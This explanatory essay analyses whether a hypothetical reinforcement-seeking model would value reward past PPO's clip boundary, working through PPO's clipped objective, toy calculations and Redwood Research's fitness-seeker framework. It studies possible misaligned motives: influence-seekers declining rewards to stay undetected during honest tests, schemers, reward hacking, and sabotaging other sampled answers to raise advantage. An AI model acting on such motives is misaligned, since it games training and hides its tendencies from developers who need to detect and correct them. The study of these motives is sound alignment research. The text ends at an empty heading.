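# Would an agent that seeks reinforcement care about reward beyond PPO's clip boundary?

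## The argument and the training terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, the training process gives the outcome a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make actions with good outcomes more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced one such algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was tested on simulated robots and video games. Developers later used it for language models. PPO limits how far one round of training pushes the probability of any one action, and several newer algorithms keep this limit. In the usual setting, the push stops once the action is 20% more probable than it was at the start of the round.

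Suppose a trained model wants its own actions to become more probable, which is what reward brings about in training, rather than wanting reward for its own sake. Would it care about reward beyond the amount that takes it to that limit? For example, the model might choose between a safe answer that earns a reward of 10 and a gamble on one that may earn 100, where either reward is enough to raise the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the point at which PPO stops raising it. A model that wants reward may well gamble, but one that wants its answer to become more probable seems to have no reason to.

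### From reward to reinforcement

A *policy* is the trained model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, or *state*. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is usually the next token, which is a word or part of one. Some training code treats a whole answer as a single action, as Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A *sample* is one action the policy took in training, together with what followed from it.

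The *reward* is the number that the training process assigns to an outcome. Rewards can arrive at several moments, so algorithms work with the *return* of an action, the discounted sum of the rewards that come after it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Developers of language models usually set $\gamma$ to 1 and give a single reward when the answer is complete. The return for every token in the answer then equals that reward.

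A return of 10 may be good in one state and poor in another, so the algorithm compares it with a *baseline*, an estimate of the return that does not depend on which action the policy took. PPO trains a second network to estimate this baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's descendant of PPO, uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The *advantage* is the return minus the baseline. An action with a return of 10 has an advantage of 3 if the baseline is 7, and −2 if the baseline is 12.

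Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, turn advantages into changes of the model's weights. The basic rule moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is an average over the samples at hand. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the weights so that the sampled action becomes more probable. The advantage $A$ multiplies it. A positive advantage pushes the action's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and a large one pushes harder than a small one.

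*Reinforcement* is the change training makes to an action's probability because of how a sample of that action turned out. The argument about the clip boundary depends on distinguishing reinforcement from reward. A reward of 10 with a baseline of 10 gives an advantage of 0, so it doesn't change the action's probability. With a baseline of 12, the same reward makes the action less likely.

PPO works in *rounds*. In each round the current policy collects a *batch* of samples, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one. It then goes through the batch in smaller portions and adjusts the weights after each portion. One pass over the whole batch is an *epoch*, and a round can contain several epochs. At the end of the round the algorithm discards the batch, and the updated policy collects a new one.

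### What PPO clips

Updating repeatedly on the same batch saves data, but the samples came from the policy as it stood at the start of the round, and they become a poorer guide as the weights move away from that point. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on one batch with the plain policy gradient often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. An earlier method dealt with this by keeping each update within a *trust region*, a neighbourhood of the old policy, which meant solving a constrained optimization problem at every step. PPO aims at a similar effect with a simpler formula.

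The formula uses the *probability ratio*, an action's probability under the policy that training is now updating, divided by its probability when the data were collected:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio is 1 at the start of every round. A ratio of 1.1 means that the action has become 10% more probable since then. PPO adjusts the weights so as to increase

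$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is a small number that the developer chooses, commonly 0.2.

The first product in the bracket, $\rho A$, grows when a good action becomes more probable or a bad action becomes less probable. Used alone, it would keep pushing a good action toward certainty based on a single batch. The second product is the same, except that the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. The objective then takes the smaller of the two products, and the effect depends on the sign of the advantage.

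| Advantage | Ratio | Plain product | Clipped product | Minimum | Push on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | up |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | up |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | down |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | down |

When the clipped product is the smaller one, the objective doesn't depend on the ratio, so its slope is zero and the sample doesn't contribute to the update. A sample with a positive advantage pushes the ratio up and stops contributing above the upper limit, while one with a negative advantage pushes it down and stops contributing below the lower limit. These two limits are the *clip boundary*. The table also has two rows in which the ratio is outside the limits but the sample still contributes. In both, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a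 good action rarer or a bad one more common. Taking the minimum keeps the sample's full contribution in these cases, so it can help reverse the change.

Nothing in the formula caps the reward or the advantage. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, makes this easier to see by proving that the bracket equals

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ A + \epsilon |A|\big)$$

The ceiling grows with the advantage, from 1.2 for an advantage of 1 to 60 for an advantage of 50. A sample reaches it at a ratio of 1.2 in both cases. Below that ratio, the larger advantage has fifty times the weight in the gradient.

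The clip also does not keep the ratio inside the limits. It only stops the sample from pushing the ratio further. Liu points out that for a single sample with a positive advantage, every ratio from 1.2 upward gives the same, maximal value of the objective, so that sample does not pull an overshooting policy back. Other samples can also push an action's ratio past the boundary, because all samples affect the same weights. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for its teaching version of the algorithm, warns that a new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and the code stops a round early when the average distance between them grows too large. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes the clip as a limit on the objective's incentive, not a hard trust region.

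An epsilon of 0.2 scored best of the three values that Schulman and colleagues tested on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs of each task. They scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy's score and 1 was the best result on each task. The average was 0.76 for an epsilon of 0.1, 0.82 for 0.2 and 0.70 for 0.3. Without any clip or penalty, it was −0.39, below zero because of a very low score on one task. These were small control problems with small networks, and developers of language models have since tried other values, but 0.2 remains a common default.

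### The argument and its source

The argument comes from *Fitness-Seekers*, a post that Alex Mallen wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026. It describes a family of goals that training might produce by accident, in which a model aims to be selected by the training process or aims for something close to that, such as reward. The post mentions clipping twice. In the passage on models that seek the return on each action, Mallen suggests that clipping could make the incentives of different actions within one episode conflict slightly.

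In footnote 11, Mallen adds that clipping keeps an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% per step, so beyond some point a higher return no longer corresponds to stronger selection. A pattern of thought that cared about expected return would then give up too much in the hope of very high returns, and training would favour it less than a pattern that aimed directly at its own future influence on the model's behaviour. Mallen also thinks it quite plausible that the first pattern survives in a form that cares little about the size of very large returns.

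The footnote is about which motives training would favour, while the question about the clip boundary assumes an agent that seeks reinforcement and asks how it would act. Both rest on the same supposed fact about PPO. Mallen's post calls the mechanism "advantage clipping", which, taken literally, is a different procedure. If training cut every advantage above 5 down to 5, a return that beat the baseline by 50 would have the same effect as one that beat it by 5, from the first weight update onward. PPO uses the full advantage of 50 and stops the sample from contributing to the gradient only when the probability ratio reaches the boundary. The footnote's description of probabilities moving by about 20% is closer to what PPO does, though "prevents" is too strong.

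Because PPO clips the probability ratio rather than the advantage, a claim that training is insensitive to very high returns requires showing, in each case, that the reward in question would move the ratio to the clip boundary. If PPO clipped the advantage itself, that insensitivity would follow from the definition.

With that repaired, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's goal tracks reinforcement. Between two courses of action, it prefers the one that training will strengthen more.
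2. Reinforcement stops rising at the clip boundary. Once a sample has pushed its action's ratio to 1.2, a higher reward for the same sample would have pushed it no further.
3. The agent's choices reflect this. It knows, or behaves as though it knew, where reinforcement levels off, and it gives up nothing for reward beyond that point.
4. So the agent has no reason to pursue reward past the clip boundary.

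The conclusion follows if the three premises hold in the sense the argument needs, but each can fail on its own and needs a different kind of check. Checking premise 1 starts with defining what the agent seeks, since "reinforcement" can mean the push from one sample, the change over a whole round, or the model's lasting influence. It also requires judging, at the very end, whether training could produce an agent with that goal. Checking premise 2 means calculating how much reinforcement a batch gives for each level of reward, testing whether the clip takes effect in training as developers actually run it, and correcting for the common practice of rescaling the advantages in a batch before using them. Checking premise 3 requires deriving the agent's choices, including those it makes when it is unsure what reward an action will bring.

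The phrase "reward past the clip boundary" tends to hide a gap between premise 2 and the conclusion. The boundary is a ratio of probabilities, not an amount of reward, and PPO's formula contains no number that marks where reward becomes excessive. The phrase makes sense only as shorthand for reward above the amount that would bring a sample's ratio to 1.2 in a given training set-up. That amount depends on the baseline, the size and number of weight adjustments, and the rest of the batch, and it may not exist. If a round makes only one small adjustment and the ratio reaches 1.03, no reward the agent could realistically earn lies past the boundary.

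Premise 1 is an assumption about a possible agent, which is all the argument needs, and it does not follow from the mathematics of PPO. PPO strengthens actions whether or not the model has any notion of being strengthened. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner distinguished reward as a goal from reward as the thing that shapes a policy. He argued that people who speak of an agent that "maximizes reward" often assume that the agent wants reward, when the algorithm only strengthens some computations and weakens others. In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever computations were active in the network at the time, probably those for noticing rubbish and reaching for it, so the robot may end up caring about rubbish and not at all about the button. On this view, an agent that seeks reward or reinforcement would be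 a special case that needs its own explanation. In 2025 Turner softened this point for language models, conceding that a model that has read a great deal of human text may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training might strengthen them.

The argument from clipping matters in practice because it affects how developers could recognise an agent that seeks reinforcement. Redwood Research proposes what Mallen calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward should do so if it believes the offer. If the argument is sound, a model that wants reinforcement might not care about the maximum as such, so not choosing it would be weak evidence of good motives.

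### Two actions at even odds

A small example with one state and two actions, X and Y, illustrates the argument. The policy takes each action with probability 0.5. Either action ends the episode, so the return equals the reward. The clip boundaries are at probability ratios of 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose the policy takes X and the reward beats the baseline. Training raises the probability of X, and the sample contributes to the gradient until that probability reaches 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The sample can therefore add at most 0.10 by itself, ignoring any overshoot in the last update. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, Y has then fallen to 0.4, a ratio of 0.8, which is exactly the lower boundary. A sample of Y in the same batch with a reward below the baseline would also shift probability from Y to X, and it would stop contributing at the same moment.

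*UP* (2026), a proposal for loosening the clip in language model training, uses *probability capacity* to mean how far a probability can rise before the clip blocks the update. This capacity depends heavily on the starting probability. For a token at 0.01, with the upper boundary at a ratio of 1.28, a value now used for language models, it is only 0.0028. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system that set the upper boundary farther from 1 than the lower one, gives two examples at the ordinary ratio of 1.2. An action at 0.01 can rise to 0.012. An action at 0.9 would reach the boundary at 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1, so the upper clip can never stop it. The same is true of any action that starts the round above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If an agent is already that likely to take an action, premise 2 fails whether or not the agent cares about reward. An action that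 starts at even odds can reach the boundary, so that case gives the argument a fair test.

If training leaves X at 0.6 when the round ends, the next round measures its ratios from 0.6, so the ratio for X starts again at 1 and the upper boundary moves to 0.72.

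## Decide what the agent is taken to seek

Under Premise 1, the agent's goal tracks reinforcement, but several goals fit that description. PPO's clip limits some of the quantities the agent might pursue but not others, so whether the agent would care about reward past the boundary depends on which quantity it pursues.

### From an action to influence

An earlier post of Mallen's, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), sets out the differences with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It traces how an action in training comes to affect what the model does in deployment, when its developers put it to work. With the step that the later Redwood Research post adds, the return on the action, the main line of the graph is:

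action → reward → return → selection → influence in deployment

The last two steps concern what Mallen calls a cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the model that affects its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the model would act without it. One could estimate this by disabling the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how much the action probabilities change. Selection means that a pattern gains influence. This happens in training because the algorithm makes successful actions more likely and strengthens the computations that led to them.

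In this scheme, a seeker of X is a pattern that favours whichever actions the model expects to lead to X. The definition concerns choices, so the network doesn't need to represent X explicitly. The relevant seekers aim at different points on the chain.

The *reward-on-the-episode seeker* aims at the total reward of the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. Reward here means the number that training uses. An agent that only wanted a high number in the log files could edit them, but training would not reinforce doing so if the number it used stayed the same.

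A *return-seeker* aims at the return on its current action and doesn't care about the returns on the episode's other actions. In most language model training, it behaves the same as a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because one reward at the end serves as the return for every token. The two behave differently when training scores actions separately. Suppose an overseer gives each step of a coding task its own score, which counts only toward that step. A return-seeker would take a step that earns 3 extra points but lowers the next step's score by 5, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker wouldn't, because the episode's total would fall by 2.

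The *reinforcement-seeker* aims for the next step in the causal chain, the strengthening of the action. Mallen's later post mentions an AI that pursues high reinforcement on each action, but then defines the return-seeker instead. This substitution is harmless in basic policy-gradient training, where reinforcement is proportional to return, but clipping breaks that proportionality. If returns of 10 and 100 would both raise the probability of action X from 0.5 to 0.6, a return-seeker prefers 100, while a reinforcement-seeker has no preference, at least on one understanding of reinforcement.

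The last agent in the chain is the *influence-seeker*, which seeks influence over the model's behaviour and will give up reward to keep it. In the honest tests described earlier, a reward-seeker takes a high reward offered for harmful behaviour even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas an influence-seeker declines the reward to stay undetected.

### Why the position on the chain matters

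Mallen argues that return *screens off* reward from selection, meaning that once the return is known, also knowing the reward doesn't help predict selection.

In one episode with two actions and no discounting, a reward of 6 follows the first action and a reward of 4 follows the second. The episode's total is 10, and the return on the second action is 4. In another episode, the first reward is 0, but the agent reaches the same state, takes the same second action and again gets 4. The total is now 4, but the return on the second action hasn't changed. Policy-gradient training subtracts the same baseline from that return in both episodes, so it strengthens the second action equally. Once that return is known, the episode's total adds no information about how much the second action is reinforced.

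The same reasoning applies to the clip. If returns of 10 and 100 both leave X's probability at 0.6, then once we know that probability, knowing the return adds no information about it. Reinforcement screens off return here, just as return screened off reward before. This is why the reinforcement-seeker is treated as a separate type.

However, screening off holds only relative to a particular graph. Developers also test their models and retrain or discard those that do badly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges that reward then no longer accounts for all of selection, and the same must be true of return and reinforcement.

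### Four meanings of reinforcement

"Reinforcement" itself can refer to at least four quantities. The simplest is the gradient that one sample contributes to a weight update. For a sample that the clip has not switched off, this is

$$A\,\rho\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

and for a sample that it has switched off, it is zero. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at the start of a round, so in the first update this contribution grows with the advantage without limit. An agent that wanted the largest possible gradient from its sample would have a reason to pursue very high rewards, especially if each round made only one update.

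In the argument about the clip boundary, the agent instead seeks the resulting change in the probability of the action. The clip can limit this change. In the two-action example, any reward large enough to reach the boundary adds about 0.10 to the probability of X. The limit applies to each round separately, so an agent that cared about X's probability after many rounds could still gain from later rounds.

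A sample that makes X more probable in one state will usually also change the probabilities of other actions in other states, because all actions depend on the same weights. The clip uses only the ratio of the sampled action in the state where the policy took it, so it doesn't measure how much training on one mathematics problem has changed the policy on another, unless the batch also contains samples of the second problem. If the training code treats each token as an action, each token in an answer has its own ratio. Some tokens may reach the boundary while others in the same answer continue to change the shared weights in proportion to the advantage.

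If the policy shares weights with the network that predicts the baseline, a larger return can also affect the policy through the baseline's training. Schulman and colleagues specify that training must then also reduce the squared error of the prediction. If the network predicts a return of 5, a return of 10 gives an error of 5 and a return of 100 gives an error of 95. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, and the clip on the probability ratio doesn't apply to this term, so the larger return changes the shared weights more even if X stops at 0.6 in both cases. This change doesn't necessarily favour X, and it doesn't occur when the two networks are separate, as they were in Schulman and colleagues' comparison of clipping methods. But with shared weights, an agent that only wanted to change the network as much as possible would not regard returns of 10 and 100 as equivalent.

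Finally, reinforcement can mean how much an update increases the influence of the pattern of thought behind the action. This is the quantity in Mallen's footnote, and it is the hardest to calculate, because several patterns can lead to the same action and an update may strengthen them unequally. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* gives some evidence that a pattern can gain influence from training that never rewards the behaviour it tends to produce. In the experiment, a model was trained on coding tasks with only honest solutions reinforced, yet it did more reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the test instead of doing the task. The paper's explanation is that some honest solutions came with reasoning about hacks, and training strengthened that reasoning too.

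The clip limits this kind of gain only indirectly. If a pattern affects only action X, and X has reached the boundary, more reward on X does not strengthen the pattern further through the policy gradient. A pattern that contributes to thousands of actions can still gain from those inside the boundary, and it may spread to situations outside the batch. Its influence in deployment also depends on whether the developers deploy the model, a decision the clip does not affect.

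So the argument works directly only if "reinforcement" means the change in the action's own probability, as it usually does in discussions of policy gradients.

### Rewards that training already expected

The baseline separates reward from reinforcement even without clipping, and more so as the policy improves. Suppose X always pays 10 and Y always pays 0, and the baseline is the policy's average reward. If $p$ is the probability of X, the baseline is $10p$ and the advantage of X is

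$$A_X = 10 - 10p = 10(1-p)$$

The reward for X is always 10, but the advantage is 5 when the policy takes X half the time, 1 when it takes X nine times out of ten, and 0 when it always takes X. An agent that receives the maximum reward every time, exactly as predicted, therefore receives no reinforcement.

This happens routinely in language model training. *DAPO* points out that when every answer in a GRPO group is correct, every advantage in the group is zero and so is the gradient. The number of such prompts kept rising as the model improved. DAPO therefore discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. A reward-seeker would count a group with only correct answers as a complete success, while a reinforcement-seeker would gain nothing from it because none of the answers are reinforced.

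The baseline alone does not make the two agents choose differently. In a given state, X and Y have the same baseline, so subtracting it changes the amount of reinforcement but leaves their order unchanged. If X and Y are equally likely and there is no clip, the action with the higher return also gets the stronger upward push.

That stops being true if the agent can affect the baseline. If both answers in a group of two earn 10, the average is 10 and each has an advantage of 0. If one answer could bring the other's reward down to 0, the average would fall to 5 and its own advantage would rise to 5, though its own reward would still be 10. In a post for Redwood Research, Mallen lists agents that want their reward to be high relative to that of other attempts, and notes that GRPO would select for such sabotage if a model found a way to do it. A reinforcement-seeker has a reason to sabotage other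 attempts that a return-seeker lacks, and it would also have a reason to keep training's estimate of its reward low.

### Would a policy seek any of these?

Turner's distinction between being shaped by reward and wanting it counts against premise 1. As part of his case, he argues that if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, then training that selects for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. We therefore can't tell from high reward in training which of the three the agent cares about. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that optimize it.

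Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the argument wrongly treats a property of the training algorithm as a property of the policy it produces. PPO is *model-free*, meaning that it adjusts a policy without building a model of how the world responds. But the trained policy may contain such a model and use it to pursue reward. Gwern gives the example of two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever. When the experimenter swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes it. A network that receives its history of rewards as input, and has trained through such swaps, switches to the rewarded lever after perhaps five failures, even with its weights frozen.

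The two positions are largely compatible. Turner shows that training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks it, and Gwern shows that a model-free algorithm can produce one. But Gwern's example supports reward-seeking more than it supports premise 1. With frozen weights, neither lever leads to any reinforcement, so an agent that cared only about reinforcement would have no reason to switch. To pursue reinforcement as distinct from reward, a policy would need more than a history of rewards. It would need to track something about the update itself, such as the baseline or the clip, or to have learned habits that have the same effect.

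Mallen's position allows for an agent that seeks reinforcement but doesn't predict one. Under the selection model, several quite different kinds of motive lead to behaviour that training favours about equally. Agents with these motives include seekers of reward, return or influence; *schemers*, which want influence as a means to some further end; and *kludges*, bundles of narrower motives that together happen to score well. Mallen sees no special reason to think reward-seekers are the most likely of the seekers, and the same reasoning applies to reinforcement-seekers.

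Present measurements do not settle which kind a model is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, train two copies of a model on documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards, and then compare how the copies behave. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval for itself and one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid modification. All the seekers described above could respond to such a change of belief. They differ in what they would do about reward beyond the amount that takes a sample to the clip boundary:

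| What the agent seeks | Can the clip limit it? | Interest in reward past the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward on the episode | No | Undiminished |
| Return on the action | No | Undiminished |
| Gradient from one sample | Not in the first update of a round; later the clip can switch it off | Strong, because the first update has no ceiling |
| Change in the action's probability | Yes, within a round, if the ratio reaches the boundary | None, apart from overshoot |
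| Change in the whole network | In part | Some, through other tokens and any weights shared with the baseline network |
| Influence of the pattern of thought | Indirectly | Little if the pattern affects only the clipped action; otherwise it depends on what else the reward strengthens and on the developers |

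## Calculate the reinforcement one batch gives

Premise 2 holds only if, as a sample's advantage increases, the change in the action's probability over one round first grows and then levels off. Whether this happens depends mostly on how many gradient steps training takes on the same sample before it collects new data.

### One gradient step

In the two-action example, a single number can stand in for all the weights of the policy. This number is the *logit* $z$, the logarithm of the odds of X against Y, and it gives X the probability

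$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The round starts at $z = 0$, where $p = 0.5$, so the probability ratio of X is $\rho = 2p$. Suppose the batch contains one sample of X with a positive advantage $A$. Below the clip boundary, the objective is $\rho A$, and its slope with respect to the logit is $2A\,p(1-p)$.

Plain gradient ascent multiplies this slope by a step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the logit. At $p = 0.5$ the slope is $A/2$, so the first step moves the logit to $0.05A$ and the ratio to

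$$\rho = \frac{2}{1+e^{-0.05A}}$$

Epsilon does not appear in this formula because the algorithm computes the slope at a ratio of 1, where the clip is inactive, and then takes the whole step, even if it ends past the clip boundary. An advantage of 1 gives a ratio of 1.025, an advantage of 10 gives 1.245 and an advantage of 40 gives 1.76. The curve flattens as the ratio nears 2 only because a probability can't exceed 1. In the opening example, with a baseline of 5, a single step would raise the answer's probability to 0.56 after a return of 10 and to 0.99 after a return of 100.

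Language models can be trained with one weight update per batch. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one this way, using GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. The ratio was 1 whenever the algorithm computed a gradient, so the clip never took effect. The model improved at first, then drifted far from its starting point and collapsed. For an agent trained this way, more reward always means more reinforcement, and premise 2 is false.

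### Ten steps on the same sample

Now suppose training takes ten steps on the same sample, recomputing the slope after each one. Once the ratio exceeds 1.2, the slope is zero and the logit stops moving. The table shows the final ratio for several advantages. The last column uses many more, much smaller steps.

| Advantage | One step of 0.1 | Ten steps of 0.1 | Steps (of the ten) that move the ratio | 10,000 steps of 0.001 |
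|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.012 | 1.124 | 10 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.025 | 1.218 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.100 | 1.287 | 3 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.245 | 1.245 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1 | 1.20 |

The ten-step column does not rise steadily, because the clip acts only after a step has crossed the boundary. With an advantage of 4, the ratio is 1.196 after two steps, still inside the boundary, so the sample contributes in full to the third step, which raises the ratio to 1.287. With an advantage of 1, the ratio is 1.195 after eight steps, but the steps are shorter and the ninth raises it only to 1.218. With an advantage of 10, the first step raises the ratio from 1 to 1.245, and the clip then stops the sample from contributing to the second.

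The final ratio therefore depends on where the last effective step begins and how long it is. With an advantage of 8.1, the first step ends just below the boundary, and the second takes the ratio to 1.38. With an advantage of 8.2, the first step ends just above the boundary, and the ratio stays at 1.20. An agent that knew this would prefer the smaller advantage, but the drop would occur at a different advantage if the step size changed, so it's hard to see how an agent could make use of it.

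The high ratio at an advantage of 40 is a more serious problem for premise 2. Above an advantage of about 8.1, one step is enough to cross the boundary, and the ten-step curve follows the one-step curve upward again. The clip prevents a second push but doesn't limit the size of the first. Overshoot also happens outside toy examples. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its tasks.

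The numbers come from plain gradient ascent on a single sample. Most training code uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients. Many systems also rescale the advantages before the update, so an advantage of 40 would rarely reach it.

### How much reward reaches the boundary

For small steps, a formula gives the advantage at which the curve goes flat. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $N$ the number of steps. If the steps are small enough to treat the movement of the logit as continuous, then below the boundary

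$$z + \sinh z = \eta N A$$

The left side comes from adding up the reciprocal of the slope along the path, with the factor $A$ taken out. At the boundary $p = 0.6$, so $z = \ln 1.5$ and the left side is 0.82. The sample reaches the boundary if

$$A \ \ge\ \frac{0.82}{\eta N}$$

Below that point the ratio is close to $1 + \eta N A/4$, so reinforcement is nearly proportional to the advantage. The original argument depends on this several-step curve, which is almost straight up to the threshold and flat beyond it.

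The formula also lets us define "reward past the clip boundary" precisely. With ten steps of 0.1, the threshold is an advantage of 0.82, so if the baseline is 7, any return above 7.82 is past the boundary. With ten steps of 0.001, the threshold is an advantage of 82, which may be higher than any outcome in the environment can produce.

### Very many small steps

The advantage and the number of steps enter the formula only as a product. A larger advantage moves the policy faster along the same path, which ends at a ratio of 1.2. With enough small steps, every positive advantage brings the ratio to 1.2, so the last column of the table has the same value in every row.

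Liu reaches the same result without assuming anything about logits. The proof starts with the short form of the objective given earlier, $\min(\rho A,\ A+\epsilon|A|)$. This form holds because clipping the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and multiplying by $A$ is the same as clipping $\rho A$ to the range from $A-\epsilon|A|$ to $A+\epsilon|A|$. The objective takes the smaller of $\rho A$ and this clipped value. If $\rho A$ is below the top of the range, the smaller value is $\rho A$ itself, even when $\rho A is also below the bottom. Otherwise, it is the top of the range.

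When the advantage is positive, the short form equals $A\min(\rho, 1+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this stops rising at a ratio of 1.2, however large the advantage is. The ratio starts at 1 and moves in small steps, so the policy stops there, although a higher ratio would score equally well.

The second result covers an action that occurs several times in the batch with different outcomes. Let $A^+$ be the average of the advantages with the negative ones replaced by zero, and $A^-$ the average with the positive ones replaced by zero. The objective for that action is then

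$$\min(\rho, 1+\epsilon)\,A^+ + \max(\rho, 1-\epsilon)\,A^-$$

This function has three straight pieces. Its slope is $A^+$ below a ratio of 0.8, the plain average $A^+ + A^-$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and $A^-$ above 1.2. If the average is positive, the function rises up to 1.2 and has its maximum there. If the average is negative, the maximum is at 0.8. When the action had both good and bad outcomes, the function falls on both sides of the maximum, so gradient ascent moves a policy that overshoots back toward it.

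Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, describe the same structure in terms of classification. PPO's clipped objective has the same gradient, up to its sign, as

$$|A|\,\max\big(0,\ \epsilon - \operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\rho-1)\big)$$

This is a *hinge loss*, a standard loss for training classifiers, which stops updating on an example once the classifier gets it right by a set margin. The sign of the advantage is the label, its size is the example's weight, and epsilon is the margin. Huang and colleagues prove that a variant of PPO converges to the best policy, and find that the clip range affects how many updates take effect but not their size.

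With very many small steps, the threshold falls to the baseline, which is a stronger result than the original argument's. A return that beats the baseline by 0.01 gets the same reinforcement as one that beats it by 1,000, so the agent has a reason to care whether its reward is above or below the baseline, but not how far above it is.

When an action occurs several times in a batch, the sign of its average advantage determines whether its probability rises or falls, and a single large reward can change that sign. If training samples X four times, with advantages of −10, −10, −10 and 20, the average is −2.5 and the probability of X falls to 0.4. If the last advantage is 40 instead, the average is 2.5 and the probability rises to 0.6. Increasing that advantage from 40 to 4,000 would not raise the probability further.

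The other qualification is that many systems subtract a penalty for moving away from the old policy, usually a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Liu shows that, ignoring the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, the best ratio is then $e^{\bar A/\beta}$, clipped to the usual range, where $\bar A$ is the average advantage. With $\beta = 1$, an average advantage of 0.09 gives a ratio of 1.09, and the ratio reaches 1.2 only when the average advantage is above 0.18. The penalty therefore restores the curve in the original argument, because the size of a small advantage still matters however long training continues.

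### Leaks, and the effect of a constant

At even odds, X reaches its upper limit when Y reaches its lower limit. At other starting probabilities, they reach these limits at different points, and the probability of X can rise well past 1.2 times its old value without any overshoot.

Suppose action X starts with probability 0.25 and action Y with 0.75. The reward is 2 for X and 0 for Y, and the baseline is the policy's average reward, 0.5, so the advantages are 1.5 for X and −0.5 for Y. If the batch contains both actions in these proportions, samples of X raise X's probability until it reaches 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, then stop contributing. Y is then at 0.70, which is 0.93 times its starting probability, so samples of Y continue to lower it until it reaches 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. X ends at 0.40, a ratio of 1.6.

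Now suppose the baseline is too low by 1, which adds 1 to every advantage, so X has an advantage of 2.5 and Y has 0.5. As before, X rises to 0.30 and its samples stop contributing. But samples of Y now push Y up, which opposes any further rise in X, so X stays there.

Ordinary policy-gradient training would make the same expected update in both cases. Adding a constant to every advantage pushes up all actions in proportion to their probabilities, and because probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel. The clip breaks this rule because it treats positive and negative advantages differently. Liu calls this a loss of shift invariance, and calls the clip "leaky" where the best ratio lies outside the usual range. With a KL penalty, the best ratio for an action is $e^{(\bar A-\lambda)/\beta}$, clipped to the range from

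$$\min\big(1-\epsilon,\ e^{(A^+-\lambda)/\beta}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \max\big(1+\epsilon,\ e^{(A^--\lambda)/\beta}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to 1. In the first case above, with a small penalty, the upper end of this range for X is 1.6. In the second it is 1.2.

More reward for X would not have changed the outcome in either case if the baseline had stayed the same. The difference between 0.30 and 0.40 came from the sign of Y's advantage. A reinforcement-seeker that wanted to maximize X's probability would care about the returns on other actions in the batch, including how they compare with the baseline.

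### The old probability sets the ceiling

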